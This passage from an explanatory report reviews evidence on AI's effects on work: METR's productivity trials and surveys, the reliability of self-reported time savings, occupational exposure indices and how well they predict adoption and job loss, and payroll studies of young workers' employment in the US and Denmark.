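METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial were 18 percent faster with AI this time, and the newcomers were 4 percent faster. Both margins of error include zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks, and one described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. The trial therefore missed the tasks on which AI saved the most time. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off others. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the same data, estimated speedups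 of roughly 5 to 25 percent, depending on the tasks and developers, under assumptions chosen to favor high figures.

Timing the work had also become harder. Developers often started an AI agent and did something unrelated until it finished. If the agent ran for 40 minutes and the developer spent 5 minutes instructing it, the task could count as 5 minutes or 45. Workers answering the standard survey question have to make the same choice, with no guidance from its wording.

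Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly programmers, researchers and academics. It asked how much faster AI made their work and, separately, how much more valuable. The median answers were three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. AI makes some tasks so quick that people do them even though they matter little, which raises speed more than value.

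Those answers imply far larger time savings than the RPS answers do. Being three times as fast would mean that a 40-hour week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, or 80 more. A doubling of value would mean 40 more. In the RPS, both would fall in the range for more than four hours. METR's respondents are far heavier users of AI than the average worker, and only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied.

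Some respondents also seem to have exaggerated. Seven claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have been better calibrated, or they may have overcorrected.

### Whether the error would hide or invent a trend

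A constant percentage error would distort the level of the RPS series but not its direction. Correcting for an error as large as the one in Yu and colleagues' small tasks would reduce the 2.2 percent estimate to 0.3 percent, and correcting for one like the freelance programmers' would raise it to 3.5 percent. Neither group is typical of the workforce, and no study has compared RPS answers with measured time.

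A constant error per user can create a false trend when the number of users is growing. Suppose AI saved nobody any time, but every user believed it saved 5.5 percent of the week. As the share of workers using AI weekly rose from 28.2 to 39.2 percent, the average reported saving across all workers would rise from 1.6 to 2.2 percent, the same increase that FRED Blog describes as AI starting to free up real work hours. The existing series cannot rule this out, because it contains little information beyond the number of users.

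In business and financial occupations, the reported time saving from AI rose from 1.5 percent of hours in the first quarter of 2025 to 3.2 percent a year later, according to FRED. About 41 percent of these workers already used AI in 2024, so adoption alone could have doubled the figure only if more than 80 percent were using it by the later date. The average user probably reported a larger saving, although the estimates probably rest on only a few hundred people in these jobs in each survey.

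Self-reports could also make the opposite error and miss a real change, as METR's trials suggest. Its returning developers went from 19 percent slower with AI to 18 percent faster within about a year. If they had kept believing they were 20 percent faster, their answers would not have changed. The RPS's answer ranges could also hide a trend. If the fifth of users in the highest range went from saving 4 hours a week to saving 20, average savings across all users would rise by over 3 hours, but the RPS would record no change because those users would still be in the highest range.

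People may also lose their basis for comparison over time. A worker who has used AI for three years has to remember how long a report took before then, and a new graduate may never have written one without AI.

The survey could easily add ranges above four hours and an option for people whom AI slowed down, and publish the average saving per user next to the number of users. Measuring the error in workers' estimates is harder, because the same people must answer the question and have their time measured. METR thinks that carefully worded questions combined with time-use studies could produce useful signals. A few hundred RPS respondents could keep a task diary for two weeks, with AI allowed on randomly chosen days, and then answer the standard question. Repeating this every year would show whether the gap between the answers and the diaries was growing or shrinking, and researchers could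 then correct the national series.

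## What can occupational exposure indices predict?

Unlike diaries and surveys, exposure indices don't depend on workers' cooperation, so they have become a common starting point for studies of AI and employment. The better indices predict fairly well which occupations use AI most, but they are much worse at predicting which workers use it or lose their jobs.

### Scoring an occupation

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, built the most cited score, most of them while working at OpenAI. They considered 19,265 tasks from O\*NET and asked of each whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a person needs without making the result worse. They used three ratings:

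- E1: the model could do this on its own, through an ordinary chat window
- E2: the model could do this only with additional software built on top of it
- E0: neither would save that much time at the same quality

Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 each applied the ratings. An occupation's score then depends on the share of its tasks rated E1 and E2, and the researchers calculated it in three ways:

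α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

Tasks that O\*NET marks as core to the occupation count twice as much as supplemental ones. An invented occupation, the rental office clerk, illustrates this weighting.

| Task | Weight | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Write listings for empty apartments | 2 | E1 |
| Answer tenants' emails | 2 | E1 |
| Check applicants' income records | 2 | E2 |
| Match payments to tenants' accounts | 2 | E2 |
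| Show apartments to applicants | 2 | E0 |
| Inspect apartments when tenants leave | 2 | E0 |
| Translate notices for tenants | 1 | E1 |
| Schedule repairs | 1 | E2 |
| Cut keys and hand them over | 1 | E0 |
| Settle disputes between neighbors | 1 | E0 |

The weights add up to 16, of which E1 and E2 tasks have 5 each:

α = 5 ÷ 16 = 0.31

β = (5 + 0.5 × 5) ÷ 16 = 0.47

ζ = (5 + 5) ÷ 16 = 0.63

If "highly exposed" means a score above 0.5, the clerk qualifies on ζ but not on β. If one rater decides that software could inspect apartments from photographs, β rises to 0.53 and the clerk qualifies on β too. The choice of formula also changes the national estimate. By the human ratings, the share of American workers in occupations with more than half of their tasks exposed is 3 percent on α and 49 percent on ζ. The usual headline figure, 19 percent, comes from β, which gives tasks that need extra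 software a weight of 0.5 as a rough allowance for the cost of building it.

The weights also don't account for hours. If the clerk spends 28 hours of a 40-hour week showing and inspecting apartments, the tasks that AI could speed up take at most 30 percent of her time, although ζ is 0.63. A task diary would correct this by recording the hours spent on each task. Eloundou and colleagues found that weighting tasks by O\*NET's importance ratings barely changed their overall results, but the effect on a single occupation can be large. They note that barbers come out as reasonably exposed without such weights.

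People and GPT-4 often disagreed about individual tasks. They agreed 81 percent of the time on whether a task was E1, but each gave that rating to only about one task in seven, and two raters assigning E1 at random at that rate would agree about 75 percent of the time. They agreed more on the broader ζ measure, with a correlation of 0.65 compared with 0.22 for α.

### Scores from abilities and patents

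*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) compares six published exposure scores and adds a new one. Edward Felten and two colleagues published a score in 2021 that starts from human abilities rather than task ratings. They asked 2,000 online respondents whether each of ten AI applications, such as translation or image recognition, could be used for each of O\*NET's 52 abilities. An occupation scores high if it relies heavily on the abilities that respondents linked to AI applications.

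Michael Webb's 2020 score measures how often verb-object pairs similar to those in AI patent titles appear in an occupation's task descriptions. Steele and Cruz point out that this method favors inventions involving hardware, which developers are likely to patent, over the writing and analysis that a general chatbot can do. A 2018 score by Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues uses 23 criteria to rate how suitable work is for machine learning.

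The choice of method can reverse which workers appear to be at risk. *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), an International Labour Organization brief, explains that older automation measures pointed to lower-paid workers in routine jobs, while newer ones point to analysts, administrators and managers. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.07 between Webb's score and a measure that combines several scores, compared with 0.96 for ratings by GPT-4 and ChatGPT-5.

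Even indices that agree overall can differ widely on one job. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) scores how far AI agents could take over whole workflows, and its ranking has a correlation of 0.84 with Felten's across 193 occupations. But postal clerks are 16th on Felten's index and 159th on the newer one, which gives lower scores to jobs that require physical presence. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) reports that human raters gave medical transcriptionists a score of 0.23, while GPT-4 gave them 0.87 using the same rubric.

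Exposure scores also depend on which AI model does the rating. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three recent models apply the Eloundou rubric to identical tasks. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models, and agreement between models was as low as 57 percent of ratings. Michelle Yin reports in *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026) that the share of occupations with "high direct exposure" ranged from 14 to 51 percent across four models.

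### Help, replacement and demand

A high exposure score can mean that AI will replace a worker or make the same worker more valuable. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not distinguish between the two. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of 750 million Chinese job ads, used AI models to rate work separately for exposure and for human complementarity, meaning how much the work still benefits from a person working alongside the AI. The two ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.11. Handling customer complaints, for example, scored high on both.

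Steele and Cruz use a standard production formula to show why this matters. A firm makes ten reports with ten units of software and ten units of analysts' time:

reports = (0.5 × software^ρ + 0.5 × analysts^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ measures how easily software can replace analysts. If the software becomes twice as effective and the firm keeps all its analysts, the firm can produce 13.3 reports when ρ is −1 and software and analysts are complements, or 14.8 when ρ is 0.8 and they are close substitutes.

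If customers still wanted only ten reports, the same formula implies that the firm would need 6.7 units of analysts' time in the first case and 1.8 in the second. To keep everyone busy, it would have to sell a third more reports in the first case and almost half more in the second. The analysts' exposure score could be the same in all these scenarios, because it doesn't include ρ or any information about customers. It also leaves out what the software costs and whether the firm is allowed to use it on confidential files.

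### Why scores go out of date

The Eloundou ratings describe what language models could do in early 2023, as *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) stresses. The researchers counted working with images as needing extra software, and GPT-4's ratings gave graphic designers and actuaries an α of zero. An E2 rating requires only that somebody could build the software, and doesn't specify when. Two occupations with the same β could therefore be affected years apart, and Eloundou and colleagues explicitly made no prediction about timing.

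Rescoring the occupations with newer models creates a different problem. GPT-4 rated economists as 10 percent exposed, GPT-5 as just over 50 percent and Claude as 80 percent, according to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*. Better AI probably explains some of the rise since GPT-4, but it probably doesn't explain the gap between GPT-5 and Claude, because they rated the same tasks under the same rubric. If a researcher used the newest model every year, a rising score could mean that AI had become better at the job or that the new model tended to give higher ratings.

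One way around this is to keep the rater the same and vary the technology. Dominski and Lee (2025) had AI models, including ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assess tasks at five stages of technology, from traditional machine learning to AI agents. The results give an order in which AI might reach different occupations, but not how quickly, because the speed at which each stage reaches ordinary workplaces depends on employers, prices and regulation.

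### Who actually uses AI

The best check on the scores is the adoption data from Bick and colleagues, who have asked workers their ten-task questions in the Real-Time Population Survey since August 2025. Four rounds up to May 2026 covered nearly 14,000 workers, who did 4.7 of the ten tasks on average. An occupation's adoption rate is the share of its workers who use generative AI for their job at all, and a task's is the share of people doing that task who use AI for it. Rankings by adoption rate were fairly stable between rounds, with correlations of around 0.8 for occupations and 0.75 for tasks.

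| Adoption rate | Occupations above it | Tasks above it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | More than 80% | More than 40% |
| 50% | 40% | Less than 3% |
| 70% | 16% | None |

Bick and colleagues call this pattern widespread but shallow. Some workers in most occupations use AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half do. Rates ranged from 5 percent among animal caretakers to 87 percent among computer and information research scientists. Among individual tasks, the highest rate was 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information.

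An occupation can have a high rate of AI use even if none of its tasks does. Suppose everyone in a job does five tasks and 30 percent of them use AI for each one. If the same people used it every time, 30 percent of workers would use AI for at least one task. If use on one task were unrelated to use on another, 83 percent would. Real occupations are somewhere in between.

These rates measure how many people use AI, not how long they use it. More workers use AI than in late 2024, but the average time each user spends with it at work has hardly changed. Bick and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds because some people use AI without noticing.

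### How well the scores predict use

Bick and colleagues compared the adoption rates with six scores.

| Score | Correlation with adoption | Differences between occupations explained |
|---|---|---|
| Felten, from abilities (2021) | 0.73 | 53% |
| Eloundou, ζ | 0.70 | 50% |
| Eloundou, β | 0.63 | 40% |
| Webb, from patents (2020) | 0.48 | 23% |
| Eloundou, α | 0.21 | 5% |
| Brynjolfsson, suitability for machine learning (2018) | 0.08 | 1% |

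The narrow α score predicts AI use poorly, although it was meant to describe AI that people could already use in 2023. People now use AI for many tasks that the raters thought would need additional software. Felten's score predicts use best, even though it dates from before ChatGPT. A 2024 survey in Germany by Ilse Lindenlaub and colleagues, which Bick and colleagues describe, also found the scores only moderately predictive of use.

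The largest prediction errors went in both directions. From the ζ scores, Bick and colleagues would have expected 61 percent of medical secretaries and 54 percent of receptionists to use AI, but 17 percent and 8 percent did. Clerical jobs like these often involve confidential records and fixed procedures, which may keep AI out, although the survey didn't ask about workplace rules. Special education teachers, who have more freedom in how they plan their work, used AI more than predicted, at 71 percent compared with 39 percent.

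Some of the other surprises may be sampling error. The rate for laundry and dry-cleaning workers was 49 percent, more than twice the predicted rate. But Bick and colleagues include any occupation with at least 20 respondents, and in a sample of 20, a rate of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 22 points either way. The biggest misses among hundreds of occupations will also tend to be those with unusual samples. Receptionists are a large group, and the gap for them is too wide to be explained by sampling error.

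The scores are weak predictors of whether an individual worker uses AI. Detailed occupation explains less than 18 percent of the variation in use, and the ζ or Felten score explains about half of that. Bick and colleagues conclude that use depends heavily on the individual worker. In their data on single tasks, the task explains 11 percent of the variation in use, and the task and the person together explain 44 percent. Age, education and sex account for little of the difference.

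People may have to spend time learning what AI is good for before they apply it more widely. Workers who had already used AI six months earlier used it for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users did. Early users may just be more enthusiastic, so the researchers also looked at workers whose other tasks were commonly done with AI. Those workers were more likely to use it on the remaining task too, which fits the learning explanation. An exposure score can't capture these differences between workers, because everyone in an occupation has the same score.

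### Predicting unemployment and job loss

Use is an easier thing to predict than job loss. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, tested a decade of exposure scores against monthly records of unemployment benefits from every US state between 2010 and 2020. For each broad occupation, state and month they calculated:

unemployment risk = people receiving benefits ÷ (people receiving benefits + people employed)

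The best single exposure score explained 10.7 percent of the variation in unemployment risk, and most explained far less. The scores also hardly agreed with one another, with one explaining on average only 11 percent of the variation in another. Together, the scores explained 30 percent of the variation in unemployment risk. Adding them to a model that already included education, skills, state and time of year raised the share explained from 57 to 76 percent. Frank and colleagues take this as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment.

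The evidence is weaker than that increase implies. The records cover only 22 broad occupational groups, and each group's scores hardly change over the decade, so a dozen scores together can nearly identify the group. The combined scores could then pick up differences unrelated to AI, such as construction workers claiming benefits more often than managers, even after the adjustment for skills. The records also end before ChatGPT existed, so they can't show an effect of today's AI. In the full model, higher exposure to language models was associated with slightly lower unemployment risk.

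The study shows that headcounts can be misleading. An occupation's share of employment and its unemployment risk had a correlation of only −0.13, so many people may still lose their jobs in a growing occupation.

Findings conflict for the years since ChatGPT's release. Dominski and Lee linked their exposure scores to the CPS and found lower employment and higher unemployment in more exposed occupations. *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, tried five measures of exposure and found little sign of harm with any of them.

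Yin and colleagues show that the choice of rater alone can produce such a conflict. They compared employment across US counties before and after the spread of generative AI, using the same data and method each time but a different model's scores for the occupations. Exposure was associated with a significant fall in employment when they used one model's scores, and with a small rise that could have been due to chance when they used another's.

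Better scores wouldn't separate the effects of AI from those of remote work either. Steele and Cruz describe a 2026 study by Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler of job ads and hiring in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. It found a correlation of 0.7 between whether a job can be done remotely and whether generative AI can do it, and remote work better explained the fall in entry-level hiring.

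### Sorting workers into groups

The scores are still useful for sorting workers in other data, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues do with payroll records and Jiang and colleagues do with time diaries. Sorting requires only a ranking of occupations. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) had nine AI models score British jobs. The share of jobs scored above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent across the models, but the ranking changed much less, so the study uses ranks throughout.

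Sorting errors still make effects harder to find. Suppose that, in the earlier ATUS calculation, a quarter of the 450 diaries classed as exposed really belong in the comparison group of 1,350, and that the same number of diaries in the comparison group come from exposed workers. The measured gap would then be two-thirds of the true one, and the smallest detectable change would rise from 52 minutes a weekday to 78.

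Adoption rates would sort workers by their actual use of AI instead of by what AI could do for them. But adoption can respond to the job market, for example when an employer who can't find staff turns to AI. Felten's 2021 score avoids this problem because it predates ChatGPT's release, and it predicts adoption as well as any other score. In Northwestern's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Yin and colleagues recommend that any study using AI-generated scores report results from several models. A researcher working with the ATUS could sort the same diaries by Felten's score, by adoption rates and by several models' ratings, and check whether the estimated change in hours has the same sign each time.

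## What do payroll data show about AI replacing workers?

Exposure scores become more useful when researchers combine them with payroll data, which cover enough people to track one age group in one set of occupations month by month. In the United States, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs has fallen well behind that of other young workers since late 2022. Economists disagree about how much of this gap is due to AI. In Denmark, where researchers also know which employers have adopted AI, those employers do not account for a similar fall there.

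### From payslips to an employment index

Each monthly record at ADP contains a worker's employer, year of birth, job title and base pay. ADP's researchers had matched its 7,000 or so standardized job titles to official occupation codes. For the first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in August 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept full-time employees aged 18 to 70 at companies with records for every month from January 2021 to July 2025. They then gave each occupation its β score from GPT-4's ratings and divided them into five groups, from least to most exposed.

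To compare groups of different sizes, they turned headcounts into an index:

employment index = headcount this month ÷ headcount in October 2022

If the number of young workers in exposed jobs fell from 1,000 to 940, the index would be 0.94. The payroll sample included 250,000 to 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25 each month. The Current Population Survey (CPS) included only 26 to 53 software developers of that age each month, and its estimates for such small groups often changed by 20 percent or more from one month to the next.

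Keeping the same companies throughout stops the index from jumping when a large employer joins or leaves ADP, but it leaves out start-ups and companies that closed. The five groups contain equal numbers of occupations but different numbers of workers. In November 2022, the most exposed group had 38.3 percent of the sample's workers and the least exposed had 6.4 percent, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which publishes the results as a monthly dashboard.

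By July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 6 percent since late 2022, while employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same groups had grown by more than 9 percent. In the three less exposed groups, employment grew by 6 to 13 percent in every age band. Employment of the youngest software developers fell nearly 20 percent from its late-2022 peak, and employment of young customer service agents also fell. Employment of young health aides, whose work is among the least exposed, grew faster than that of older aides. Trends in base pay hardly differed between more and less exposed jobs.

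### Comparing workers inside the same company

Those figures could be misleading if the companies that employ many exposed workers had a few bad years for reasons unrelated to AI. The table below shows employees aged 22 to 25 at two hypothetical companies.

| | Exposed jobs | Least exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Company A, which loses a quarter of its customers | 40 → 30 | 20 → 15 |
| Company B, whose sales hold steady | 20 → 20 | 40 → 40 |
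| Both together | 60 → 50 | 60 → 55 |

Within each company, the number of exposed jobs changes by the same percentage as the number of other jobs. Combining the two companies produces a gap that looks like an effect of AI, with exposed jobs falling by 17 percent and the others by 8 percent.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues make that comparison with a regression for each age group:

log(expected headcount) = company's usual staffing in the exposure group + company's overall change that month + gap for the exposure group that month

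The second term controls for anything that affects all of a company's young workers equally, such as lost customers or more expensive loans. The third term is the result, the gap between the most and least exposed groups. For 22- to 25-year-olds, it was 12 log points, or a relative decline of about 11 percent, although the figure in the abstract is 13 percent. The estimates for other ages were much smaller and not statistically significant.

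The regression includes only companies with at least ten workers of the relevant age in every month, so the result applies to larger employers. It also can't control for a shock that affects exposed jobs but not others in the same company. If a company hired too many programmers in 2021 but the right number of janitors, it would later employ fewer programmers relative to janitors even without AI.

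### The gap since 2025

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, summarize the latest revision of the study, with data through June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups had fallen by about 11 percent since November 2022, and employment of people the same age in the other three groups had grown by about 10 percent:

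relative employment = 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

The researchers now report a 19 percent gap, up from 15 percent in July 2025 on the same measure. This figure pools all companies, so it isn't an update of the earlier 13 percent, which came from comparisons within companies. About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. If those jobs grew for reasons unrelated to AI, such as rising demand for home care, the 19 percent overstates what happened to the exposed ones.

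Even if AI caused the entire gap, it would have affected few jobs. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of the 4.6 million people in the dashboard's sample in November 2022. If two-thirds of them were in the two most exposed groups, as in the whole sample, the gap would be about 47,000 jobs, or 1 percent of the sample. This is consistent with the researchers' conclusion that AI has caused no widespread displacement. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that, across all ages, employment has grown since ChatGPT's release by 1.1 percent a year in the most exposed jobs and 2.0 percent in the least exposed. Among the youngest workers, employment in the most exposed jobs fell by 3.8 percent a year.

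The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updated the dashboard on October 21, 2026, reports that the youngest workers' losses in exposed jobs are deepening, with weaker signs of the same pattern up to age 34. In the year before the update, employment of young women fell by 5.4 percent in the most exposed jobs and by 3.6 percent in the least exposed. Employment of young men fell by 3.1 percent in the most exposed jobs and rose by 1.1 percent in the least exposed. Women's recent losses are therefore less closely tied to exposure than the overall trend suggests.

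The dashboard also ranks occupations by how often people hand tasks over to Claude instead of working through them with it. Young workers' employment has fallen, or grown more slowly, in occupations where a larger share of use is automated. Occupations with more collaborative use show no clear pattern. These results are consistent with AI replacing young workers. However, Claude use also tends to be higher overall in occupations with more automated use, so the ranking partly reflects how much people in a job use AI. In the 2025 version, the results were similar when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out occupations with little use.

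The decline in young workers' employment came mainly from companies hiring fewer of them, not from more of them leaving. Suppose a company has 100 employees aged 22 to 25. Each year about 25 of them turn 26 and leave the group, another 15 quit, and the company hires 40 replacements. If it cuts hiring by a tenth, it will have 96 employees in that age group a year later without having dismissed anyone. The same cut would barely change the number of employees in their forties, because companies hire few people that age in a typical year. Any hiring freeze in office jobs would therefore shrink the youngest group first, whether or not AI caused it.

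### Interest rates, overhiring and timing

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, attribute the fall in employment in AI-exposed jobs to interest rates. According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), they argue that the fall began months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, as the Federal Reserve started a series of rate increases that totaled more than 5 percentage points.

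Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that the most exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and hardly exposed to AI. When they split occupations by sensitivity to rates, young workers in the most exposed jobs did worse than average in both halves. Their data on rate sensitivity are less detailed than the exposure scores and don't distinguish workers by age, so young workers could be more sensitive to rates than the figures imply.

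In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) tested the interest-rate explanation with Census Bureau data on hiring and employment. Industries with high AI exposure did not react unusually strongly to unexpected changes in monetary policy. Such changes could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment by mid-2025, but not for the sharp drop in hiring at the most exposed firms. Interest rates therefore probably explain some of the gap, but not most of it.

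Another possibility is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped. A US tax change in 2022 also prevented companies from deducting software development costs immediately, which made programmers more expensive to employ. But the pattern remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out either computer occupations or the information sector. They add in the 2026 revision that exposed young workers had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position by November 2022, so the later fall went beyond a correction. These checks are less convincing for companies outside technology, which may also have hired too many office staff.

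The objection about timing is harder to dismiss. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues extended the sample back to 2018, employment in the most exposed group was already growing more slowly from around 2020, although not when they ranked occupations by Claude use. In the comparison inside companies, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and they attribute the earlier fall at least partly to other factors. An effect starting in 2024 is more plausible than one starting with ChatGPT's release, because few people used AI at work in 2023. But the 19 percent gap is measured from November 2022, so it includes the earlier fall.

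The gap also shrinks when the researchers allow for differences in education, and it may partly reflect remote work. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work explained the fall in entry-level hiring better than AI did. The Stanford researchers still find a gap after allowing for remote work, but their 2025 test was limited because people could do only two occupations in the least exposed group from home. The highly exposed occupations that people can't do remotely include bank teller and travel agent, which were losing work to websites long before generative AI.

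### Whether ADP's clients resemble other employers

ADP's clients are not a random sample of American companies. They are somewhat concentrated in the Northeast and tend to grow faster than the typical firm. The dashboard's sample is narrower, limited to 25,000 companies that stayed with ADP for five years and to workers whose occupation ADP could identify.

The gap is larger in these payroll records than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights one of its surveys. They consider Tucker's raw figures broadly consistent with their own, so it is unlikely that ADP's client list alone produced the pattern.

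They also report a problem with their main safeguard, the within-company comparisons that the 2025 paper used to rule out shocks to individual companies. After they improved how they process the data, these comparisons still gave results in the same direction, but the results depended more on the exact choice of method. The evidence that AI caused the gap is therefore weaker than it looked a year earlier.

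### Employers that have adopted AI

The ADP data don't show which companies use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) provide this information for Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. With the national statistics office, they surveyed workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. The late-2024 round had 25,000 respondents at 7,000 workplaces. They matched the answers to monthly tax-based records of every respondent's earnings, hours and occupation through December 2024.

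The study compared earnings and hours before and after ChatGPT's release, both between people who used chatbots and similar people who didn't, and between workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that didn't. In each comparison, earnings and hours changed by the same amount in both groups, and the margins of error rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. This was also true of people who used chatbots every day or said they saved a lot of time.

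Young workers' employment fell in several of the exposed occupations in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged AI than elsewhere. The researchers calculate the most that adoption could have contributed. About 43 percent of workplaces encouraged chatbots, and the data rule out a fall of more than 0.33 percentage points in young workers' share of jobs at those workplaces:

largest possible contribution = 0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

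Young workers' share of jobs in these occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points over the period, so encouragement by employers could explain at most a quarter of the decline.

The Danish result also has limits. About 40 percent of workers had used chatbots even where the employer did nothing to promote them, so the study compares workplaces with more and less AI use, which makes any effect look smaller. A company that stops hiring because it expects AI to take over the work soon, or because it loses customers to a rival that uses AI, could count as a non-adopter. The records end in December 2024, about a year after the American decline became noticeable in comparisons within companies, and before AI agents were in wide use. Humlum and Vestergaard argue against large indirect effects because 99.5 percent of people who had never adopted chatbots reported no effect on their earnings. But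 the survey reached only people who had a job, so it can't settle the question.

In the United States, by contrast, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at companies that adopted generative AI compared with others, while senior employment hardly changed. But the pair infer adoption from job ads. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that ads for AI skills reveal much about the use of general tools such as chatbots, and companies that advertise for AI specialists may also be reorganizing in other ways.

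Studies that find no overall effect don't necessarily contradict the ADP results. The Budget Lab at Yale, which uses the CPS, found little relationship between exposure and total employment, and the ADP data also show only small differences when all ages are combined. Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis found that employment rose in more exposed sectors in US data through 2024. A sector can grow because AI makes its companies more productive, even if those companies hire fewer juniors.

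In other countries, weak hiring is easier to document than its cause. SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, reports that researchers have found negative effects on the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in Britain as well as the United States, starting in 2022. In Canada, *The Weakest Link* attributes more than 89 percent of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring, with layoffs still relatively low. That calculation includes no measure of AI, and a hiring slowdown across many kinds of employer can produce the same pattern.

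Analysts at the St. Louis Fed disagree about why young people are struggling in the labor market. *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* links 45 percent of the decline in young people's employment rate to changes in demand for jobs that AI affects. *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) attributes young people's difficulties to companies hiring and firing few workers. New entrants depend on vacancies, so they suffer first when hiring slows.

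### What a headcount leaves out

A payroll headcount changes only when somebody joins or leaves. If AI cut the work of 100 full-time clerks by 10 percent, and their employer shortened each clerk's week by four hours, the lost hours would equal ten full-time jobs, but the headcount would still be 100. Unlike the ADP index, the Danish records include hours, but only those that enter official records.

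The Danish survey shows that work can change without affecting employment, in ways that a task diary would record but payroll data wouldn't. Humlum and Vestergaard found that AI had created entirely new tasks for about 8 percent of chatbot users at workplaces that did nothing to promote it, and about 17 percent at workplaces that did. Eighty-five percent of users put the time they saved into other job tasks. According to a summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 42 percent of the new tasks involved producing content, 35 percent reviewing AI output or checking compliance, and 26 percent building AI into the way people work. Some of the new tasks fell to people who had never used a chatbot. Teachers, for example, now have to check whether students wrote their own homework.

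The Danish records showed only one change, which was movement between occupations. By December 2024, chatbot users were working more in their current occupation than similar non-users, by about 4 percent of a full-time job, because more of them had recently switched into it. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. A headcount for a single occupation would record each switch only as a worker lost or gained.

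Payroll data also exclude freelancers and contractors, unless an agency employs them. If the paralegal's firm replaced a freelance translator with AI, its headcount would stay the same. And when a firm leaves a junior post empty, no record identifies the graduate who would have filled it. That person might be unemployed, studying, or working as a health aide. Work as a health aide would raise the index for less exposed jobs and widen the measured gap a second time.

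### The 1.5 million missing jobs

One way to estimate how many people companies never hired is to compare employment with its earlier trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The institute attributes the gap more to slower hiring than to layoffs and considers AI a possible cause.

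The estimated shortfall depends heavily on the assumed job growth trend. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, an earlier estimate by Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, extended the 1.9 percent annual growth of 2015 to 2019 in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services through 2026. Employment was about 8 percent below that path, which implies roughly 34.5 million actual jobs and 37.5 million expected ones, a shortfall of about 3 million. If growth had naturally slowed to 1.4 percent a year after 2019, the same calculation would give a shortfall of about 1.7 million.

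Job counts also depend on the definition of white-collar work. AEI's *The AI Jobs Bloodbath That Keeps Getting Postponed* cites figures from The Economist showing that the US has added roughly 3 million white-collar jobs since late 2022. Those figures count people in certain occupations, such as management and professional jobs, while Levanon counts everyone in certain industries. Levanon's count therefore includes a bank's security guards but leaves out a hospital's accountants.

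The missing-jobs estimate is weak evidence about AI because it compares employment with a projection rather than with similar jobs that AI didn't affect, so it includes every cause of slower hiring. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) itself lists corrections to pandemic overhiring and efforts to streamline operations among the causes, alongside automation. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), employment in these industries peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI can't have caused the first part of the decline. Output in the same industries kept growing, which would fit either AI raising productivity or companies managing with fewer staff after hiring too many.

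### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

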